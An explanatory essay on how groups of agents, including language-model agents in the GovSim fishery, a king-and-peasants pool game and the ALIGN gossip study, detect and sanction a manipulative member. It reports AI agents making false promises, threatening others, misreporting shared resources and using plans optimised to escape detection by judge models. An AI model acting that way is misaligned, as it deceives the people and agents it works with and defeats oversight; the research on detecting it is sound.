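# How groups of agents detect and resist a manipulative member

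## The problem of one agent exploiting a shared resource

A shared resource is a stock or fund that every member of a group can draw on, and whatever one member takes is no longer available to the others. Fishing grounds and pastures are the classic examples. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share such a resource will ruin it. Each herdsman on an open pasture, he reasoned, keeps adding cattle because he gets all the income from each extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage. Hardin thought that only outside regulation or private ownership could prevent this. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered with field studies of communities that had managed shared resources well by themselves. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues, 2025) recounts other critics' objection that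 Hardin had described a pasture without any rules, whereas real commons have them.

In Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons", every herdsman is tempted to add more animals to a shared pasture. A different problem arises when most members of a group would cooperate but one exploits the rest by taking too much, lying, or turning them against each other. The others then have to identify the exploiter, and enough of them have to act together to stop it.

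### A fishery with five boats

An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested language models as agents in a simple fishery, part of their GovSim simulation. The lake holds at most 100 units of fish. In each round, five agents catch as much as they like, and whatever they leave doubles, up to the limit of 100. If each agent takes 10 from a full lake, the remaining 50 double to 100 for the next round, and they can repeat this forever.

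Now one agent takes 20 each round while the others stay at 10. Their total catch of 60 reduces the stock from 100 to 40, which then grows to 80. The next catch of 60 leaves 20, which grows to 40. In the third round the agents try to take 60, but only 40 is left, and the fishery collapses.

The other four can save the lake by cutting back to 7.5 each. The group then takes 50 in total, including the exploiter's 20, and the lake recovers fully every round. But the exploiter's extra 10 comes from the 2.5 that each of the four gives up, and someone who looked only at the lake would not see this.

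The longer the other agents wait to react to the exploiter, the more they must cut their own catch. Because the fish double each round, the group can take half the stock without shrinking it. At a stock of 80, the sustainable catch is 40. The exploiter takes 20 of that, so if the four other agents first react in the second round, they must drop to 5 each to keep the stock steady. At a stock of 40, the sustainable catch is 20, and the exploiter takes all of it.

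Whether an agent gains from exploiting a shared resource depends on how much it values future payoffs. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one round later is worth today. At 0.9, a fish next round is worth 0.9 of a fish now, and 10 fish a round forever are worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. An agent that takes 20 a round until the lake fails gets 20, then 20 again, then perhaps a third of the last 40, which together are worth only about 49. Overfishing becomes the better choice if the discount factor is below about 0.77. But if the others take less so that the lake survives, the agent can take 20 a round forever, which is worth 200 at a discount factor of 0.9. A patient exploiter therefore wants the others to keep cooperating and has a strong reason to manipulate them.

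The others have some reason to tolerate this, because catching 7.5 forever is worth 75 to each of them, compared with about 24 if they stay at 10 and the lake fails. Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium when no agent gains by deviating alone. If the agents choose fixed catches and the discount factor is 0.9, everyone taking 10 is an equilibrium, and so is one agent taking 20 while four take 7.5. In the second equilibrium, no victim can do better by changing only its own catch, so to get back to 10, the four need some way to change what the exploiter does.

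### Defection, manipulation and honest error

Defection means taking more, or giving less, than the cooperative arrangement requires. An agent defects if it takes 20 openly, or if it takes 20 in a panic because it fears the others are about to. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists such panic buying, along with deception and threats, among six kinds of uncooperative behaviour. A manipulative agent also deceives, threatens or divides the others to gain at the group's expense. In the fishery, it might promise to take 10 next round and then take 20, falsely report that the lake is down to 60 so that the others hold back, or threaten to empty the lake if anyone complains. Or it might give one neighbour 3 fish a round to stay out of any protest. That neighbour then has 10.5, more than it ever got from honest fishing, and the exploiter still keeps 17.

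*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) defines manipulation more narrowly, as influence that distorts, withholds or arranges information in ways that undermine an informed decision, and treats coercion separately. Threats and open side payments fall outside that definition, but a group being exploited still has to deal with them. The paper also distinguishes false claims about the world from false commitments about future conduct. This distinction is useful for detection because anyone who can measure the stock can check a false report about it right away, while a false promise looks the same as a true one until the round is over.

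A free-rider is a member that enjoys a common benefit without contributing its share. Manipulators can do worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's foul-dealer, who gains by leaving the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. By this test, the agent that takes 20 fish while the others live on 7.5 is only a free-rider, at least if the others are patient, because if everyone took as much as they could, each would get 20 fish once and nothing afterwards. An agent that persuades the other four to leave their boats in harbour for a round, and then empties the lake, is a foul-dealer.

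An honest error can look like cheating. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but the other fishers can't observe intent, only catches and messages. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a knowledge base together, treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and a systematic bias that correlates with the quality of the material as a sign of an adversary. By this rule of thumb, a fisher who takes 14 one month and 7 the next might have a faulty scale, while a cheat takes too much every time. The rule can mislead in both directions, because a scale that always reads low makes an honest fisher take too much every time, and a clever cheat can include a few small catches.

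### What resistance takes

Stopping an exploiter involves four tasks: noticing the harm, identifying who caused it, agreeing on a response, and bearing the cost of that response.

Exploitation is hard to notice because the lake's stock stays at 100 as long as the victims take less to make room. A falling stock is also weak evidence of an exploiter, since a group can run down a resource without one. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) let four copies of one model draw on a shared energy reserve. The copies were instructed to keep their own electricity supply going and could not communicate. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all ran the reserve down once demand exceeded the most it could replace. The researchers calculated that self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would have sustained it.

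Identifying the agent who takes too much depends on what members can observe. If they see only a total catch of 60, they can't tell whether one agent took 20 and four took 10 each, or all five took 12. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty among AI agents that learn side by side, where it can be unclear whose actions caused an outcome. It also notes that agents often respond to over-extraction by extracting more themselves, which in the fishery would hurt the innocent along with the guilty. A group does better if it can direct its response at the offender. Reputation, meaning what members believe about an agent's past conduct and use to decide how to treat it, lets all members benefit from one member's observation, but a liar can corrupt it.

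A sanction is a penalty that members impose on another member for its conduct, such as a fine, a refusal to deal, a reprimand or expulsion. Members who agree on the culprit may still disagree on the sanction. In the commons that Ostrom studied, fines started small and rose only for repeat offenders. One reason, as Pedrazzini and colleagues explain, is that infractions often follow from extreme events, and the people imposing the fine could easily end up in the same position. Such leniency makes sense where honest error is common, but it also lets a manipulator commit a first offence with little penalty. The members who act together against a manipulative agent form a resistance coalition, and the quorum is the smallest number of participants at which their joint action succeeds or leaves them better off.

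Suppose that imposing a sanction uses up 4 fish a round and brings the exploiter back to 10. The four victims together gain 10 fish, so the group is better off, but each victim gains only 2.5, so any member who imposed the sanction alone would lose by it. Each member therefore prefers that others do the sanctioning, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

The Swiss village of Törbel, one of Ostrom's examples, handled each of these tasks. In 1483 the villagers founded an association to regulate their common land. Nobody could send more cows to the meadow than they could feed over the winter, so villagers could spot an offender by counting cows. Elected officials checked compliance and collected the fines. The village had therefore decided in advance how to respond to violations and who would enforce the rules. Agents who meet without such an association have to improvise all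 of this while the exploiter is part of the group.

### Coordination problem or prisoner's dilemma

How hard it is to form a coalition depends on what one resister can achieve alone. Suppose two of the four victims, A and B, can each resist at a cost of 2 fish a round, while the other two stay out of it. In the first case, the exploiter gives way only if both A and B resist. Everyone then returns to 10 fish, and A and B keep 8 after paying the cost. A resister who acts alone changes nothing and keeps 5.5. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

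| | B resists | B stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 8, 8 | 5.5, 7.5 |
| **A stays quiet** | 7.5, 5.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

A does better by resisting if it expects B to resist (8 against 7.5), and by staying quiet if it expects B to stay quiet (7.5 against 5.5), so both resisting and both staying quiet are equilibria. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau in which hunters can bring down a deer only together but can each catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives the deer a value of 4 to each hunter, the hare 3, and a lone deer hunter nothing. With those numbers, a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either will go for the hare. In the fishery, A should resist only if the chance that B joins is above 0.8.

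If each resister's effort instead has an effect on its own, one resister reduces the exploiter's take from 20 to 15, which leaves 8.75 for each of the other four agents. Two resisters reduce it to 10.

| | B resists | B stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 8, 8 | 6.75, 8.75 |
| **A stays quiet** | 8.75, 6.75 | 7.5, 7.5 |

A does better by staying quiet whatever B does, getting 8.75 rather than 8 if B resists and 7.5 rather than 6.75 if B doesn't. The same holds for B, so both stay quiet and get 7.5, although both would prefer the 8 they would get by resisting together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs when both resist and when neither does are the same as in the coordination problem, but the remedy is different. In the coordination problem, A and B only need to convince each other that they will resist, because neither then wants to back out, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma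 each would break that promise unless some further reward or penalty held them to it. The coordination problem also gives the exploiter an easier way to prevent resistance. It only has to lower A's confidence in B from 0.85 to 0.75, which a rumour might do without the exploiter having to bribe or defeat anyone.

Real groups often fall between the cases in the two tables. If two resisters are enough and four agents could resist, a third agent who sees two already acting would rather stay out and keep 10 than join and keep 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses voting similarly. One more vote is worth casting only at the exact threshold, and a voter who does not know how many others will turn out can reason that a vote is either futile or superfluous. Free-riding returns as soon as the group is larger than its quorum, and formal models of punishment by quorum are meant to solve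 this problem.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Skyrms takes a dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 2, and cheating a cooperator 4, and lets the players meet again with probability 0.6 after each round, which acts as a discount factor. A conditional cooperator cooperates until its partner first defects, then defects in every later round. Someone who always defects against such a player collects 7 in total on average, while two conditional cooperators collect 7.5 each. Cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection, which pays 5 each, and the players still need to trust one another to reach the better equilibrium.

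Skyrms is pessimistic about hare hunters switching to stag. In most of the models he surveys, a population of hare hunters never switches or soon drifts back. A lasting switch is more likely when agents can learn whom to deal with. Stag hunters then find each other and prosper, and if they do so quickly enough, others slowly copy them. This suggests that, for a group being exploited, the freedom to choose partners may matter as much as the power to punish. However, none of these models includes an agent that tries to keep the stag hunters apart.

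### Populations of AI agents

This problem now matters in practice because companies run many language-model agents side by side. These are programs that let a large language model choose actions and send messages over many steps. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that agents will interact with each other more than people interact with people or with agents, and that this will happen before anyone understands what makes such interactions go well. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a team of agents shares a fixed daily pool of credits for paid online services. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) lists three ways an agent that starts out well-behaved can turn bad: someone injects a goal into it, it relies on poisoned output from a tool or knowledge base, or it runs in a compromised deployment.

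Nine cases bear on the four tasks. A simulated fishery shows how quickly one uncooperative agent can do damage, and a study of gossip among language-model agents examines how a group learns whom to distrust. Experiments with human groups, and a formal model in which punishers wait for a quorum, address who bears the burden of punishing. A game about a leader who divides potential resisters shows how an exploiter can counter resistance. Agents playing the board game Diplomacy face broken agreements, and learning agents in the Junior High Game face a pair of thieves. The last two cases involve language models. In one, the agents can fine or expel a member, and in the other, alliances end up serving the manipulator. Many of the AI experiments used small or older models, so their results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

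## One uncooperative agent in a simulated fishery

Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, the source of the five-boat fishery, in 2024 to find out whether language models can share a resource. Each simulated month, the agents choose their catches privately, the program publishes what each of them took, and they discuss it in ordinary language before the remaining fish double. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 units, and a run counts as a survival if the lake lasts 12 months. Two other settings use the same arithmetic, one with sheep on a pasture and one with factories that pollute a river. Since catches are public, every agent knows who took too much last month, but not why or what that agent will do next.

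Even without an exploiter, most of the fifteen models never kept a resource alive for the full year. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53.3% of runs. In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell to 33.3%, and the average agent's total catch dropped from 66 units to 34.8. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then reduced it towards the group's level after the others talked to it.

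The four best models overused the resource by 22% more when they could not communicate. But the agents seldom used conversation to hold anyone to account. Only about 1% of their utterances fell into the category that covers excuses and punishment, and an agent that had caught more than the others usually avoided talking about it.

### Six kinds of uncooperative behaviour

The greedy newcomer had a selfish goal but could still change its behaviour. In 2025, Kulshreshtha and colleagues put four agents in GovSim's three settings for 12 rounds and used a separate program to hold one of them to one of six uncooperative behaviours.

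Greedy exploitation means taking more than a fair share. In strategic deception, the agent makes non-binding promises to cooperate and plans to break them. An agent that seeks a first-mover advantage fishes early, leaving the others only what remains. Panic buying, or overfishing out of fear, can create the very shortage the agent feared.

The threatening agent announces that it will catch 25 units every month and will empty the lake if anyone objects. In a lake of 100 units, the other three agents could save the stock by giving in and catching 8.3 each. The threat is hard to refuse because this is not much less than the 10 a round that the best cooperative groups took.

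The last behaviour, punishment, means harming those who break rules or compete with the agent, even if the agent is harmed too. In a sample plan, the punisher sets a limit of 8 units, below what those cooperative groups took, and promises to catch 40 units in every later round if anyone exceeds it. An ordinary catch of 10 would therefore trigger the punishment. Before the first round has begun, the plan also names agent 4 as a culprit who will take 15 units in round 7, though the program can revise this during the run.

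### How the program plans the exploitation

The program uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of its four steps. It first writes five candidate plans, each with a message and a catch for every round, and details such as the stock level at which panic begins. It then rejects plans that break the rules of the setting or don't fit the intended behaviour. Next, it scores each remaining plan from 0 to 1 on fidelity to the behaviour, expected gain, difficulty of detection and persuasiveness, and picks the one with the highest average. After every round, it edits the rest of the plan to account for what has happened, changing as little as possible and keeping the basic tactic.

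The program rewrites the exploiter's instructions each round to keep it exploiting the fishery, however well the other agents argue. The experiment therefore measures the harm that a determined exploiter does, but provides little evidence about whether a group could have persuaded a less determined one to cooperate.

Much of the damage came from the uncooperative agent's help with planning, which the other three agents did not have. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined survival, total take, equality and restraint into a health score, on which a perfectly cooperative group gets 100. In the fishery with GPT-4.1-mini, an uncooperative agent that followed a single unchecked plan reduced the score to 51.1. Choosing the best of several plans reduced it to 27.0, and the full planning procedure reduced it to 16.1.

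The marks for difficulty of detection are less trustworthy. A sample plan for greedy exploitation gets a perfect 1.0, although its messages include "I don't care about tomorrow." Either the program applied the criterion backwards or it misjudged the plan badly. In the definition of greedy exploitation, the agent hides behind polite language, but its instructions are to be openly selfish, which makes it easy to detect.

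### How fast the stock collapsed

The table shows results averaged over the six behaviours for groups in which all four agents cooperate and groups with one uncooperative agent. Overuse is the share of catches above the sustainable limit.

| Model | Runs surviving 12 rounds: all cooperative / one uncooperative | Rounds survived | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% / 20% | 12.0 / 6.0 | 0% / 17% |
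| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% / 0% | 12.0 / 5.2 | 0% / 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 80% / 0% | 10.0 / 3.5 | 8% / 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% / 0% | 8.0 / 2.0 | 34% / 77% |
| Mistral-Large | 33% / 20% | 6.7 / 4.6 | 24% / 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% / 0% | 1.0 / 1.0 | 43% / 80% |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise these results as perfect stability under cooperation and rapid collapse with one uncooperative agent. Cooperation was perfectly stable only for the two GPT models. Cooperative groups of Llama-3.3-70B lost the resource in four of five runs, and Mistral-7B groups lost it after one round with or without an exploiter. For GPT-4.1-mini, the drop from 12 rounds to 5.2 is good evidence that one bad member can hasten collapse. For Mistral-Large, the difference is small compared with the spread between runs. The newer models that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested also ran down their energy reserve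 with no exploiter among them, so poor baselines are not limited to old or small models.

In the fishery simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, greedy exploitation and first-mover advantage destroyed the stock fastest, followed by threats and panic buying. Lakes lasted longer with a deceiver, probably because an agent that wants others to believe its promises can't take the maximum from the start. They lasted longest with a punisher, which does nothing unusual until somebody exceeds its limit.

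A group has little time to stop an openly greedy member. If three agents catch 10 units each per round and the fourth catches 25, a lake of 100 units falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and collapses in the fourth round. The group has three conversations in which to respond before then.

The other agents could see catches, complain, and change how much they fished, but they could not fine the uncooperative agent or vote to expel it. Other experiments with GovSim have since given agents a vote on expulsion. These collapses are therefore evidence about groups without sanctions, and the same models might do better if they had some.

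### Telling a manipulator from an honest agent

Before a group can sanction one member, a person or model has to read the record and decide whom to flag. Kulshreshtha and colleagues had three people read 30 conversations from the fishery, five for each behaviour, and mark whether the intended behaviour was present. They found it in 29. (The paper's text lists the one miss under panic buying, but its table lists it under strategic deception.) This confirms that the program produces the intended behaviour. It doesn't show that the readers could have detected a manipulator without accusing innocent agents, because every conversation contained a manipulator and the readers knew which behaviour to look for.

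*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* comes closer to the real task. It uses the conversations and decisions of an actual team of people and AI over 25 rounds. Language models could detect malicious behaviour as it happened, without information specific to the team's task. This is encouraging, but how far a group can rely on such a model also depends on how often it flags honest members.

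Some of the six behaviours should be much harder to judge than others. Open greed and threats are obvious. A deceiver looks like a cooperative agent until it first breaks a promise, and a panic buyer makes the same catches as an honest agent that has misjudged the stock. A punisher can look like the group's most conscientious member because it keeps its own catch low and talks about rules.

Judges who flag any agent that catches more than the sustainable amount may accuse many honest agents. This rule would have produced no false alarms among the cooperative GPT agents, but 34% of the catches in cooperative groups of Llama-3.3-70B were above the limit. At that rate, if one agent in ten were a manipulator and judges flagged all the manipulators, about three quarters of the flags would fall on honest agents.

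Deceptive messages also appear to be a poor sign of hostile intent. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation with instructions that never mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals. A judge that treated every deceptive message as proof of hostile intent would have raised more alarms per message in the groups that had no conflict.

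### The arithmetic of false accusation

Suppose that one agent in ten is a manipulator, and that a judge catches 80% of manipulators and wrongly flags 10% of honest agents. Among 100 agents, the judge flags 8 of the 10 manipulators and 9 of the 90 honest agents. Only 8 of the 17 flags (47%) are correct, so expelling every flagged agent would remove more honest agents than manipulators.

How often the same judge's flags are right depends heavily on how common manipulators are. In a group of four with exactly one manipulator, as in the experiments above, they would be right 73% of the time. If only one agent in a hundred were a manipulator, they would be right about 7% of the time. A detector tested only in groups that contain a manipulator will therefore look better than it would in a population where most groups have none.

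One remedy is to require flags from two independent judges. Both judges would flag the same 64% of manipulators (0.8 × 0.8) and the same 1% of honest agents (0.1 × 0.1). In the population of 100, that is 6.4 manipulators and 0.9 honest agents, so 88% of the agents flagged by both judges are manipulators. However, this rule misses 36% of manipulators, compared with 20% for a single judge.

Whether one judge is enough depends on the sanction. With one judge, the group sanctions 9 innocent members for every 8 manipulators, which makes sense only if a wrongful sanction does less harm than a correct one does good. With two judges, it sanctions about one innocent member for every seven manipulators. A single flag may be enough to ask an agent to explain its catch, but expelling it calls for something closer to the two-judge standard.

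The 88% figure assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, but two judges built on the same model may not. They learned from the same data, so if one flags a clumsy but honest excuse as a lie, the other probably will too. GovSim has its models always choose the most probable next word, so two copies given the same instructions and transcript should return the same verdict. A double flag would then be right 47% of the time, the same as a single flag. If the second judge repeats the first half the time and decides independently otherwise, a double flag is right 59% of the time.

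A manipulator can make this worse by preparing for a particular judge. The planning program is supposed to favour plans that are hard to detect, and it relies on a language model's opinion of which plans those are. If the group's judges used the same model, the exploiter would in effect have already tested its plans on them, and adding more copies of that judge would not help.

A second opinion is more useful if it comes from a different model or draws on different evidence. That evidence can come from gossip, if the member sharing it dealt with the suspect on another occasion, or from further rounds, if the group counts flags instead of acting on the first one. A judge that reviews everyone afresh each round, with independent errors, will flag 72% of honest agents at least once in 12 rounds. If the group acts only on four or more flags, it will sanction fewer than 3% of honest agents and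 still catch nearly every manipulator that misbehaves throughout. But in simulations with GPT-4.1-mini, the lake lasted only 5.2 rounds on average when an uncooperative agent was present, which leaves little time to collect four flags. Waiting for several flags therefore suits slow deception better than open greed, which takes less time to detect.

### When the exploiter controls the information

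In the simulations described so far, all agents had equal rights and could see the stock. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent in a group of four more power than the others. The agents share a pool of $120, which doubles after each round up to that limit. Three "peasants" choose first and may take up to $30 each. A "king" then sees what they took and may take any amount of what remains. In another version, the peasants can't see the pool's true size, and the king announces a figure before they choose.

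Across six models, the kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so every time. This rate is weaker evidence of spontaneous dishonesty than it seems, because the instructions told the king that the announcement need not match the true value and warned the peasants of this too. In five of the six models, the kings mostly underreported the pool.

If the pool holds $96, for example, the sustainable total is $48, or $12 each. If the king announces that it holds only $72, peasants who believe this will calculate a fair share of $9 each. The king can then take $21 without shrinking the pool, gaining $9 a round at the peasants' expense.

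Borah's results mostly fit this picture. Across the six models, the pool lasted an estimated 0.7 fewer rounds when the king could misreport, a difference that could easily be chance. But kings who could misreport took a larger share of what was left, and payoffs were less equal. The effect on the pool could be much larger for individual models. Gemini-3.1-Flash, one of five models that Borah tested separately, kept the pool going for all 12 rounds under a king who could not misreport, but for only 3 under one who could.

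Peasants who know the previous pool and everybody's catches can check the announcement by subtracting and doubling. Borah gave the models 50 such problems. Llama-3.3-70B got 4% right and GPT-4o-mini 6%, while o4-mini solved all of them. But o4-mini's pools lasted only 1.2 rounds on average in the game. Even if its peasants knew the king was lying, they had no way to speak to each other or penalise the king, and they overused the pool themselves in most of their turns.

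Limiting the king's power helped more. In another version, the dominant agent, now called a boss, still moved last and saw what the others had taken, but could take no more than $30. Across the same six models, pools lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king that could not misreport. With GPT-5, they lasted all 12 rounds under a boss and 3.8 under such a king. The boss often took more than its share, but the cap limited the damage without any agent having to identify an offender or agree on a sanction.

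## Gossip and reputation among language-model agents

In GovSim, the program published every agent's catch each month. When members can't observe each other's conduct, they depend instead on what a suspect's past partners report. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such gossip is enough for self-interested language models to identify a member that exploits the rest and cut it off. The system it tests is called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network).

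In ALIGN's main game, members share no common resource and exploit each other by accepting help and never giving any. Cooperation depends on indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who are known to have helped others, and the only sanction is to refuse help. Refusal harms only the offender, and the refuser keeps what it would have given up to help, so this sanction seems to avoid the second-order free-rider problem. However, refusing can damage the refuser's own reputation.

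### The donation game

Each round of the repeated donation game pairs agents at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor either pays a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or does nothing. Each agent then switches roles and gets a new partner. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor. Zhu and colleagues set c to 1 and b to 5, so each agent gains 4 over two rounds if everybody gives and nothing if nobody does.

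Whether giving can last depends on who learns of the donor's choice. Under private monitoring, only the donor and the recipient know. The choice doesn't affect how anyone treats the donor later, so the donor does best to keep its unit. Under perfect public monitoring, every agent sees every choice. With gossip, only the pair sees the choice, but the recipient then broadcasts a true or false message about it to the whole group.

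Suppose that all choices are public and that donors help only recipients who have never refused anyone. A donor that gives loses c now and receives b in the next round, which is worth γb today, where γ is the discount factor. If it refuses, it keeps c but forgoes b. Giving is therefore worthwhile if γb ≥ c, or equivalently γ ≥ c/b. If this pattern continues forever, the payoffs −c, +γb, −γ²c and so on add up to (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

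With c = 1 and b = 5, the threshold discount factor is 0.2. At a discount factor of 0.5, always giving is worth 2, compared with 0 for refusing. At 0.1 it is worth about −0.5, so a rational donor refuses. If c were 4, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.8. The game must also have no known end. In a known last round, a donor has no future to protect and refuses. Giving in the round before therefore brings no future help, so donors refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

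Zhu and colleagues show that the same threshold applies with gossip if recipients report truthfully. But universal defection remains an equilibrium at any discount factor. If every other donor refuses regardless of the messages, an agent that gives loses 1 and gets nothing back. The same happens if the messages are unrelated to what donors did. Gossip thus turns the problem into something like a stag hunt, because each agent gives only if it expects the others to read the messages and act on them.

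### Why refusing help can cost a good name

The proof for gossip has a gap. Its strategy has donors refuse any recipient that someone has reported as a defector, and recipients truthfully report every refusal. Suppose Luke, who has a clean record, must decide whether to help Max, who has a bad one. If Luke refuses, Max truthfully reports the refusal, and nobody helps Luke again. Luke would do better to give up 1 unit of payoff to help Max and keep his good name, so he has no reason to carry out the punishment. One repair is for listeners to judge each agent by its latest act as donor and to excuse refusals to recipients with a bad name. The c/b condition then holds again.

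Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player a public score that rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. A player with threshold k helps anyone whose score is at least k. In a simulated population of 100, where successful strategies left more offspring, players with a threshold of 0 had replaced all others after 166 generations. Nowak and Sigmund also noted that a player lowers its own score by refusing to help a low scorer. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026), later models found that image scoring fails to stabilise cooperation once players make mistakes, such as failing to give help they intended to give.

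A group that uses image scoring can also lose its protection against exploiters without any member behaving badly, because players who help everyone can replace those who help only players with good reputations. When Nowak and Sigmund let new strategies appear by mutation, both types did equally well while there were no defectors, so the indiscriminate helpers spread by chance. Defectors then exploited them until discriminating players returned.

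To find better rules, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules that label players good or bad based on what the donor did and on the reputations of both donor and recipient. Eight of these, now called the leading eight, keep cooperation stable. The table compares image scoring with two of the eight, using the versions in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026).

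| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Under both simple standing and stern judging, Luke can refuse to help Max and keep his good reputation. Stern judging also penalizes members who are too kind, by giving a bad reputation to anyone who helps Max. Both rules need more information than image scoring does, because an observer has to know the recipient's reputation to judge the refusal. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that observers in large societies often lack this information.

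### When observers disagree

The leading eight work if everyone agrees on who is good. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) let each player keep its own list of good and bad players. Each bystander saw 90% of the interactions, and observers misread 5% of what they saw.

One misreading can spread widely. Suppose Luke wrongly believes Kate refused someone, and refuses her because of it. Everyone who still thinks well of Kate now sees Luke refuse a good member and marks him as bad. Some of them then refuse Luke, and anyone who missed the earlier episode marks them as bad too. Under stern judging, players' opinions of each other eventually became random.

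Hilbe and colleagues then had each of the eight rules compete with unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. Players tended to copy whoever did better. Helping had a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, as in ALIGN. Players followed simple standing 0.5% of the time and stern judging practically never, and defectors took over in both cases. Only consistent standing did well, with players following it 89% of the time. But when all players followed it, cooperation fell below 70% once observers misread more than 5% of actions.

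These players could not talk to each other. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules which fail when opinions are private may work once members share and discuss what they know. Another remedy is to replace the two labels with finer grades. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that this can stabilise cooperation.

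Gossip also helps by reaching more members. Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation can last only if the probability of knowing a partner's reputation exceeds c/b, or one in five with ALIGN's numbers. Their simplified model also requires a minimum average number of rounds, which with the same numbers is 1.5 if everyone knows everyone's reputation but 9 if players know only a quarter of them. In simulations where about ten bystanders saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20 but only 18% of a population of 100. A broadcast that everyone reads would remove this disadvantage of large groups.

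### What ALIGN's agents do

Each ALIGN agent has two modules that call the same language model. When the agent is a recipient, it uses the gossip module to choose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and write a public message of under 150 words. A complaint expresses mild disappointment, while criticism expresses a harsh judgement. One recipient wrote that Max's repeated defection "undermines trust and reduces potential gains for all." When the agent is a donor, it uses the action module to read the full log of messages and its own history, then decide whether to give. After each round, the donor and recipient each write a short reflection and keep it in memory.

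The instructions describe every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and don't ask it to cooperate. But they tell each donor that the recipient will publish a permanent message that may affect how others treat the donor. The agents therefore only had to work out whether reputation was worth 1 unit, since the instructions had already told them that it matters.

### Results with and without gossip

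Nine agents played 36 rounds, so each gave or refused four times and was a recipient four times. The agents believed the game would go on indefinitely. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the third column, donors could also publish their own account of what they had done. In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0, and the agents had an agreed meaning for it in only one of the two.

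| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip and self-reports | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 100% | 87% |
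| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 81% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 47% | 26% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model. For Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and Gemini the results varied so much between runs that their order means little.

High cooperation is not always a response to reputation. GPT-4o mini agents gave 96% of the time even in a game with a known end, and 100% of the time with a discount factor of 0.1, where giving loses money. They resemble the indiscriminate helpers in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never gave at 0.1, gave 80% of the time at 0.5 and always gave at 0.99. o4-mini went from giving 1% of the time at 0.1 to 97% at 0.5. These two reasoning models cooperated when giving was profitable, which complicates the disputed claim that reasoning models tend to free-ride.

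The main runs also included hints on how to look for an equilibrium. Without the hints, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini cooperated fully, while Llama's cooperation rate fell from 94% to 58% and Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%. The weaker models' behaviour seems to depend a good deal on wording.

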